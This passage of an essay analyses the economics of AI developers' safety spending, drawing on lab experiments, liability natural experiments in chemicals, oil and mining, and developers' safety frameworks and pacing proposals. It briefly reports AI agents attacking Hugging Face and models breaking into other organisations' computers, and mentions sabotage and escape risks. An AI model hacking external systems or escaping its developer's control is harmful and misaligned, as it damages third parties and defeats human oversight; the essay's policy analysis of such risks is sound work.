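| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Chips needed (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. The average loss was still €15, so this comparison doesn't show how people would respond to a larger average loss.

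Uncertainty about the number of chips needed cut purchases in half. When students knew that the group needed 150 chips, someone who expected the others to buy 15 each could spend €6 on the last 15 and save €15. When the number could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Together with the €0.05 payment, this was worth €0.20 to the buyer, but an expensive chip cost €1. Each of these chips was worth €2 to the group, so all the students would have been better off if everyone had kept buying.

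A group with 77 chips was certain to suffer the loss. Buying one more chip would not have changed that, so fear of the loss gave nobody a reason to buy one.

The students also pledged more chips when they didn't know how many they needed, almost 16 each, but then bought about 8. When they knew the number, they pledged fewer than 15 each, and 98 percent bought at least as many as they had pledged.

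Less uncertainty might do less damage. By the same arithmetic, if the students had known the required number of chips to within a range of about 15, an expensive chip within that range would have been worth its price to the buyer. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) similarly write that theory predicts cooperation below a certain level of uncertainty and failure above it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of these experiments, concludes that groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

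AI developers probably resemble the students who didn't know how many chips they needed, since nobody knows how much safety work would make a very capable system safe. If so, fear of a shared catastrophe may not be enough to make them pay for prevention, even if they all agree that it would be terrible. But developers also have an incentive to pay that the students lacked, because safety work on a developer's own model protects its customers and reputation as well as the industry.

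Barrett and Dannenberg found, as Fernández Domingos and Han did, that attitudes to risk explained very little. Between 58 and 65 percent of the students in each version were risk-averse, but they bought neither more nor fewer chips than the others. This is consistent with the theory of prevention, in which risk aversion can raise or lower spending and prudence often lowers it. A choice between coin-flip gambles doesn't separate prudence from risk aversion. The sums were also too small for a loss to change anyone's life, so these experiments can't show how a company would behave if an accident might ruin it.

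### Accidents that hurt someone else

The students in those groups were protecting their own money, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, studied harm to others with 180 students at the University of Jena in Germany. Each student, deciding alone, had a 5 percent chance in every period of causing an accident that would wipe out another student's money. The student could pay one point, worth about €0.17, to lower that chance to 1 percent.

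Without liability, a student who paid for this precaution gained nothing financially. Under strict liability, the student had to compensate the victim after any accident, while under a negligence rule they had to do so only if they had skipped the precaution. The theory predicts that nobody would pay for the precaution without liability and that everyone would pay under either rule.

Students took the precaution 50 percent of the time without liability, 66 percent under strict liability and 70 percent under negligence. Both liability rules made people significantly more careful, but by far less than the theory predicts, and the difference between the two rules was not significant. *Laws and Norms* reports on another experiment in which people could harm strangers. Liability also made those participants more considerate, though strict liability seemed to have a larger effect than negligence.

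Many students therefore paid to protect a stranger. Without liability, students who described themselves as more selfish paid less often. The head of an AI company may have similar feelings, but must also justify the cost to investors and is not in the same room as the people at risk.

Angelova and colleagues also varied the size of the harm. The potential injurer started with 40 points, and the victim could lose either 30, which the injurer could repay in full, or 50, which the injurer could not. Under strict liability, students took the precaution 68 percent of the time with the smaller harm and 64 percent with the larger one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results were similar under the negligence rule. These results support the prediction that a judgment-proof company takes no extra care when the harm grows further beyond its assets.

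The experiment doesn't test whether having too few assets makes people careless. Injurers who couldn't repay the whole harm still had at least 35 points to lose. Under strict liability, the precaution cost one point and lowered the chance of losing their points by four percentage points, so it was worthwhile for anyone with more than 25 points. A fairer test would give some participants only 10 or 20 points.

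Jacob, Lambert and Garcia (2021), in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, found that insolvency led people to invest too little. In their experiment, two participants acted as firms that jointly caused harm, and they could pay to make the harm smaller but not less likely. A judgment-proof company has least reason to do this kind of safety work, though sharing liability between two firms may also have affected the result.

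## Evidence from other hazardous industries

Companies in other dangerous industries have far more to lose than a student's 40 points. Researchers can't experiment on these companies, but a scientific discovery, a court ruling or a new law sometimes affects some firms and not others, for reasons unrelated to how the firms behave. Economists call this a natural experiment, and they compare how the two groups changed.

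Few of these studies measure safety spending itself, because companies don't generally track it (Cohn and Wardlaw 2016, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*). Researchers use data on injuries, pollution or abandoned wells instead. If a firm's work is no more dangerous than before but more of its workers get hurt, the firm is probably taking less care.

### When a danger turns out to be worse

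The US government publishes a list of substances known or likely to cause cancer. When it adds a chemical, firms whose workers already handle that chemical learn that they may face expensive claims years later, although their current income hardly changes. In the worst precedent, asbestos claims bankrupted at least 85 companies.

Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble*, studied how 2,209 firms responded when the government added chemicals to the list. They counted a firm as exposed if a survey from the early 1980s had found that at least 7.5 percent of workers in its industry handled a chemical the government later listed. They compared exposed firms with unexposed firms in the same broad sector that had been similar in size, debt and recent growth.

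In the 2010 draft of the paper, exposed firms' assets grew about 10 percent more than those of comparison firms, mostly within three years. The extra growth was 38 percent among firms already at high risk of bankruptcy, while firms at low risk showed none. About half of the growth came from buying other companies, often in unrelated businesses. The companies that exposed firms bought were larger and generated more cash for their size than those that unexposed firms bought.

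Buying another company doesn't make a chemical safer, but it gives the firm more income to pay future claims. Gormley and Matsa considered whether the firms were also investing in protecting their workers. Sales grew about as much as assets, which suggests that the firms were mainly getting bigger.

Much of this danger was fixed, because no precaution could undo past exposure. In the theory of prevention, a risk-averse firm responds to fixed danger by saving more and spending less on safety. Buying a business with a steady income is a form of saving, so these purchases fit the prediction about saving. Gormley and Matsa didn't measure safety spending, so their results can't test the prediction about safety.

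The growth seems to have benefited managers more than shareholders. Exposed firms paid takeover premiums nearly 14 percentage points higher than other buyers, and their share prices fell by an average of 1.35 percent around the announcements. Firms also grew more when senior managers owned a larger stake and so had more of their own wealth at risk. This supports the argument that a company may avoid risk because its managers are risk-averse.

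Firms with stronger outside shareholders didn't grow. Instead, they paid more money out to their owners, which puts it beyond the reach of future claimants. Limited liability gives owners a reason to do this. However, Gormley and Matsa could measure the strength of corporate governance for only 18 percent of the firms they studied.

A company can also try to avoid paying damages by outsourcing hazardous work to a separate firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that make workers ill many years after exposure. The damages can be huge, and the delay gives companies time to arrange never to pay them. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of more small corporations in risky industries.

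Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found the same pattern for workers' exposure to hazardous materials. Firms that faced claims over such exposure were less likely to handle every stage of production themselves, and small firms did more of the industry's work. These findings fit the theory that hazards tend to end up with companies that can't pay for the harm. The evidence is indirect, though, because small firms can enter an industry for many reasons, and the number of firms doesn't measure how careful they are.

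The firms that Gormley and Matsa studied had little chance of escaping liability by moving a hazard to another company, which works best before anyone has been hurt. Selling a plant doesn't remove liability for harm already done, and a court can make a parent company pay if it set up an underfunded subsidiary to avoid foreseeable damages.

### When the law changes who pays

The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites in the United States. The average cleanup costs $43 million, enough to bankrupt a small subsidiary. For years, courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay instead. Courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while courts elsewhere did so only in unusual cases, such as fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court imposed a narrow rule nationwide in *United States v. Bestfoods*.

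The ruling gave parent companies new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the two groups between 1994 and 2003. Many parents owned plants in both, so Akey and Appel could compare plants within the same company.

Over the five years after the ruling, plants in the newly protected regions raised their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15 to 17 percent. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the extra pollution probably came from weaker prevention rather than more production. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, polluted no more than before.

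This is probably the clearest field evidence that companies take less care when they bear less of the loss, and it comes closer than most to measuring safety investment directly. The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, which fits Shavell's account of judgment-proof companies. It was also concentrated in firms whose executives gained from a more volatile share price, as managers with many stock options do.

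The effect is modest, perhaps because the ruling changed only part of the incentive. A solvent subsidiary still had to pay for its own cleanups, and a separate law still regulated how working plants disposed of their waste.

Texas changed its rules in the opposite direction with a 2001 law that required oil drillers to insure against damage their own assets couldn't cover. A well that isn't plugged when it stops producing may contaminate groundwater. Before the law, a small driller could avoid the cost of plugging by going bankrupt. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set the premium based on the driller's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety record.

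Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose theirs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this schedule to measure the law's effects. The table, based on estimates in the paper's online appendix, gives the percentage of producers that left the industry each year, counted from March to February.

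| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule drove out many of the smallest firms but had little effect on the largest, as we would expect if small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to limit their costs. Firms outside the largest fifth also cut their output by about 5 percent when their renewal month arrived. In the three years before and the three years after, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output.

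Environmental outcomes also improved. Firms that left the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the law and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23 percent. Both results compare the industry before and after the law, so other changes in Texas may explain part of them.

Models in which a firm chooses how much to produce predict that it will take more care and produce less when it bears more of the harm. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance could also shut out useful companies. In Texas, larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. Boomhower found that some high-cost production stopped altogether, but its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

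Texas held $565 million in bonds to insure against the cost of plugging and cleaning up wells, less than 2 percent of the possible $37.9 billion cost, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. By April 2026 the state had a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026).

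Oil and gas wells also tend to end up with owners who can't pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, traced sales of wells across the United States. Low-earning wells are especially likely to be sold, and especially likely to go to firms with lower revenues. After a sale, a well produces about as much as similar wells do, but its owner is less likely to plug it. Ringleb and Wiggins described the same movement of hazards, but this study has better data.

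Liability can also affect what companies invent. Galasso and Luo found that product liability lawsuits appear to lead firms to develop safer devices. A company that expects to pay for the harm its products do therefore has a reason to look for new precautions as well as buy more of the existing ones.

### When money is short, and when business is booming

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from American workplaces to the financial accounts of the companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation) relative to its assets, its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the following year. The rate of injuries that caused at least one missed day of work was 6.5 percent higher. They compared different years at the same workplace, so the result doesn't merely reflect some industries having both heavy machinery and high debt.

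Bad management could still cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events outside companies' control that changed how much cash they had: a 2004 tax holiday that let companies bring foreign profits home at a reduced tax rate, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. For each event, they compared affected firms with similar unaffected ones. Injury rates generally fell when cash increased and rose when it ran short, especially at firms with a lot of debt. A typical increase in cash flow lowered injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 percent.

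The results were consistent across three unrelated events, so they are unlikely to be a coincidence. They fit the prediction that companies with tight budgets leave worthwhile safety work undone. They also suggest that neglecting this work costs owners money, since companies with higher injury rates were worth less.

Lenders can tighten the budget further. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety (2023)* examines companies that broke the terms of their loans, which gave their lenders more say over how the companies operated. The cost-cutting that followed made their workplaces less safe.

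Airlines are the best-known case because their accidents can kill hundreds of people. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Nancy Rose's 1990 finding that airlines with lower operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents. A 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues found the same, along with some evidence that debt mattered, but only for airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. These are only correlations. A badly run airline might both lose money and have more accidents. The evidence on debt is also mixed. In 2003 Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations, although their sample was small and they measured violations rather than injuries.

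A rich company can still spend too little on safety. Head offices set spending targets, and plant managers have to meet them. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, federal investigators blamed the explosion partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

A boom gives a company more money to spend on safety, but it also makes each hour of production more valuable, so the company doesn't necessarily become more careful. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates these two effects in American metal mines. When world metal prices rose, mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. But when an event brought a mine more cash without making production more profitable, injuries fell. In an ordinary boom, the incentive to produce more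 outweighed the benefit of having more to spend on safety. A developer with a limited number of chips, as in the earlier example, faces the same trade-off.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

Most of these natural experiments changed who would pay for the harm or how much money the firm had. They suggest that liability and budgets affect how careful companies are, and there is no obvious reason AI developers would be an exception. They are much weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to learning that its own systems are more dangerous. Only the carcinogen study comes close to that situation, and the response it recorded was financial.

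Founders of AI companies might respond the same way because, like the managers in that study, they have their own wealth to protect. If they learned of a danger that could ruin the company, they might buy a safer business or build up a reserve before spending more on prevention. Those steps would help the company survive a large lawsuit without making a catastrophe less likely.

Injuries and spills are common enough to track. A Texas insurer can charge a careless driller more because it has seen the driller's record, and a factory manager can see whether new equipment has reduced accidents. An AI developer, however, might have a spotless record until its first catastrophe. Cohn and Wardlaw note that even in ordinary industry, serious accidents are so rare that managers find it hard to justify safety spending to investors. It would be far harder to justify spending to prevent an event that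 has never happened.

Companies sometimes spend more on safety after a disaster. Alcoa, an aluminium producer, spent $4 million on safety improvements at one plant in 1988, after three fatal accidents there in 17 years. An AI developer can't wait for several catastrophes before deciding how much to spend.

The firms in these studies also worked under established regulators. The Environmental Protection Agency required the plants to report their pollution, and other laws still limited how much they could pollute after the Bestfoods ruling. AI developers face fewer such rules. A change in liability could affect them more, because it would be one of the few constraints on them. It could also affect them less, because without inspections and public records a victim might struggle to prove which company's model caused the damage.

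Three fifths of the oil and gas producers in Texas took in less than about $251,000 a year. An AI company worth $1 trillion could pay for any single accident described in this section, so for accidents of that size it should behave like the large producers, whose exit rate barely changed when insurance became compulsory. For a catastrophe, it would be more like the small producers, because it could pay for only a small part of the harm. If ten million people died, and each life is valued at $10 million, it could pay for only 1 percent. Texas's bonds cover a larger share of the state's projected cleanup costs.

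Hazards may not move to small firms as easily in AI as they did in chemicals and oil. Training a leading model takes more money than a small firm has, so the danger from training will probably stay with large developers. The danger from using a model is easier to hand over. A company with few assets could run a powerful model with broad access to other people's computers, and the developer could earn a fee without doing the riskiest work itself.

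The mining results may be the most relevant to AI developers at the moment. Investors and customers have given the leading companies a lot of money, which should make safety work easier to afford. But rapid growth also makes delay more expensive, and in the mines the second effect was stronger. If AI companies respond as mines did, they will be most tempted to skimp on safety when a new model is selling well, which could also be when the model is most dangerous.

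## What developers say they will do when risk rises

The leading AI developers have announced how they will respond if their models become dangerous, which a chemical company doesn't normally do for a product that might turn out to cause cancer. The announcements are in documents known as safety frameworks. Each framework lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company plans to have when a model reaches them.

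The safety spending that a framework requires rises in steps, while the developers in the economic models adjust their spending with every change in danger. A developer that does only what its framework requires spends nothing extra until a model reaches a threshold, and may then have to spend a lot. The thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, which is closer to baseline danger than to residual risk.

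### What triggers action

OpenAI has used its current style of framework since April 2025. A model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as hacking needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This works like a risk ceiling without a number, so OpenAI decides how much risk is too much.

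In August 2026, OpenAI gave an example of applying this rule. A group of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The company was also preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

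Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one must undergo a review of whether the company can make a convincing case that the risk is acceptable. The review comes before public release and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale use inside the company. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

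Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. They cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

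For known weapons, the two lists nearly match. Anthropic promises to keep its existing filters, access controls and security measures or replace them with better ones. It also expects to meet its own standard for the industry at all times.

Anthropic's promises get weaker as the danger increases, because its plan for automated research falls far short of what it thinks a developer should do at that point. It thinks the developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a major state, and that its own chief executive couldn't get around the controls. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish risk reports. It says that, acting alone, it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

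### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier rule was much closer to an unconditional risk ceiling. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A footnote made an exception, saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

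Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026, citing competition as its main reason. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

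GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any risk ceiling has this weakness if crossing it is expensive and the developer measures its own risk. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model did not cross the research threshold, but conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

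The new policy commits the developer to delay only in certain situations, which depend on rivals. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
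| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as those rivals | Yes, until it does |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise in the first row limits how long a delay can get as the danger rises. Suppose Anthropic is ten months ahead of its nearest rival and counts anything above two months as a significant lead. If it needs three months to contain the risk, it would delay for three months. If the model were more dangerous and containment took 18 months, the promise would lapse after eight, when the lead had shrunk to two months. Beyond that point, greater danger increases the residual risk instead of the delay, as it does for a developer that has reached the limit of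 its safety budget.

No developer in the table promises to delay if it is in a close race against a careless rival. The racing models predict the least safety in this case, and Anthropic had it in mind when it rewrote its policy.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 of its policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations the table doesn't cover, but the policy doesn't specify how much danger would justify a pause.

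The policy also covers the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger because rivals' models are just as dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must explain it in a risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Anthropic can therefore justify continuing more easily when rivals' models are more dangerous, but it has to explain its decision more fully.

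### A threshold crossed

Anthropic's November 2026 announcement shows what crossing a threshold commits the company to. Anthropic considers the research threshold met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and AI itself is a plausible cause. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if models normally became nine times better by some measure in a year, they would have to become 81 times better.

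METR published findings close to that line on 5 November. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

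On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to a document dated 9 November, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the prospectus concerns the company's direction while the earlier document covers only one model.

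Meeting the threshold probably didn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. As the leader, it would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no rival would soon have a similar model, but OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. The training delay that Anthropic announced later in November therefore seems to have gone beyond what its policy required.

Anthropic revised the threshold in both April and July. Under the July version, AI progress at a constant or slowing rate doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the company wants to detect runaway acceleration, which it admits it has struggled to define. But a company that can revise a threshold while approaching it has more control over its obligations than a factory has over a legal pollution limit.

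### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Under its framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. It can do so only if overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

The clause makes the most sense for misuse. Suppose that 100 people a year seek a model's help with a weapon and that OpenAI's filters stop 90 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no filters, and 80 of those 90 people switch to it. OpenAI's filters now stop only ten people from getting help, so they prevent less harm than before.

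Dropping the filters would still raise the number of people who get help from 90 to 100. A strict reading of OpenAI's condition would let it relax only safeguards that had become useless, so it would have to keep the filters. A looser reading would let it drop them, because the total would hardly change.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A rival's badly trained model doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape, so safeguards against escape prevent as much harm as before, at least until the rival's model causes a catastrophe. A clause written for misuse could cause harm if a developer applied it to every kind of danger.

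### Who decides the budget

The frameworks don't set budgets. Anthropic makes one official responsible for ensuring its policy gets enough resources, but doesn't say how much is enough. It publishes safety goals partly to force itself to fund work that is otherwise "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource" and that can conflict with commercial priorities. This admission is useful evidence because a company has little to gain from inventing it. It suggests that safety teams have to compete for resources even at a developer founded with safety in mind.

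How new evidence of danger changes the outcome of that competition depends on why the developer pays for safety. There are at least three possible reasons.

A reasonable developer in a hurry wants to prevent a catastrophe, whoever causes it, but thinks delay is also dangerous. If waiting another month would lower the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but raise the chance that someone else's does by 0.6 points, the developer waits. Learning that its own system is twice as dangerous as it thought gives it more reason to wait. But if it learns that its rivals' systems are twice as dangerous, it goes ahead, because waiting would add 1.2 points of risk and remove only 1. Tan's saviour premium comes from the same reasoning.

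If this developer's estimates are right, pressing it to spend more on safety would make the world less safe. Safety methods that remove more danger for the same delay would help. But a developer keen to win can easily persuade itself that its rivals are the greater danger.

Another kind of developer doesn't share its staff's worries but spends money on safety to keep them from leaving. Its safety budget depends on how valuable the worried employees are and how willing they are to leave. If these employees choose the safety measures, they will pick the ones that reduce risk the most for the money. New evidence of danger may change which measures they ask for without changing the budget, in which case residual risk rises. The budget grows if the evidence convinces managers or makes enough valuable employees willing to resign.

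Anthropic's chief executive describes a related pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice to fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of what talented people care about.

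A developer may also spend on safety to satisfy outsiders, such as regulators, customers or the public. It then funds what they ask for, even if other work would reduce the danger more. After a widely reported hacking incident, for example, it might pay for a large security programme but not for fixing a less visible flaw in its training methods. Danger that outsiders haven't noticed doesn't raise its safety budget. Safety researchers have more influence over this kind of developer if they work on measures that outsiders can check, such as limits on what an AI system can access.

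One company can fit all three descriptions. Anthropic justifies its rewrite as a reasonable developer in a hurry would, but it also recruits on its reputation for safety and has to satisfy regulators. So when a company raises its safety budget after bad news, the increase doesn't show why it did so or whether the money addressed the danger.

### Calls to slow the whole industry

In September 2026, Amodei argued that spending more on safety was no longer enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, he wrote. His other main concern was the attack on Hugging Face, which he took as a warning of what stronger systems might do, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

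Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of an employee, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought slowing down was worthwhile only if companies used the time well, and he listed four uses: better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. In his plan, delay and safety spending are therefore complements, whereas delay replaced spending in the earlier example of a developer waiting for free outside research.

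The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. A company that supports a general slowdown commits to less than one that slows down alone, because it can keep going at full speed until the others agree. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had taken a similar conditional position in January.

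In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he didn't specify their values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

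Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and may lengthen it later (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The company calls the wait an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström found it so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

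The difference between 14 and 60 days is roughly what the theory of racing predicts. A developer that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but a law would make them wait too. A developer can therefore sincerely want a law that requires a longer wait than it would accept alone.

Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is the strongest response to danger in any of these statements, but it depends entirely on the company's own beliefs. As thezvi objects, Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

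### How much such statements are worth

A developer that secretly intends to race gains if its rivals slow down, so it too has a reason to call for a slowdown. Rivals therefore learn little from the call alone. A call could still help in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms prefer pacing but race because each expects the other to. But the firms would need some reason to believe one another.

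Calls for caution can also serve commercial ends. They attract recruits and reassure customers, and an industry-wide slowdown could protect the leader from competitors who are catching up. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. Some details of his plan count against the charge about regulation. The rules would apply only to frontier developers, not smaller companies, and he opposes any weakening of existing liability. The waiting period would also apply first to whichever company had the strongest model.

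Some statements have legal force. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company, and a developer can revise its framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, so its own policy's promises to delay may not be enforceable.

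Investors can sue over false or missing information in a prospectus, which makes Anthropic's announcement about the research threshold more credible than a blog post would be. Anthropic's founders also acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require slower progress, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. But the threat of lawsuits encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because a warning protects them whether or not they act on it.

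Evaluators with real access would make promises harder to fake, because they could expose a company that was racing in secret. A dishonest developer would therefore risk more by making the commitment than an honest one would. However, thezvi reports that developers have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

METR's study of Anthropic's speed, which was separate from the evaluator programme, had the same problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had removed a lot from the published version and that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He argued that publishing exactly what was making Anthropic faster would show other developers how to speed up.

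## What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers' frameworks let them decide how much danger is too much, so their actions when danger rises are better evidence than their promises. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. They paused work, restricted releases and moved staff. They described these steps in some detail but published much less about their cost.

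### What is known about the amounts

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to give a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to the promised 20 percent.

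OpenAI's pledge applied only to the computing power it had in 2023, so the pledged amount would have become a small share of the total even if the company had kept its promise. If its computing power had doubled every year, that share would have been 2.5 percent by the middle of 2026.

Outside organisations have not published figures for developers' safety spending. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development. Its breakdown separates the final training of released models from experiments, but does not separate safety work from other research. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded developers on safety, giving Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. The grades cover policies and practices, so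 a company could improve its grade by publishing a policy it already followed, without spending more.

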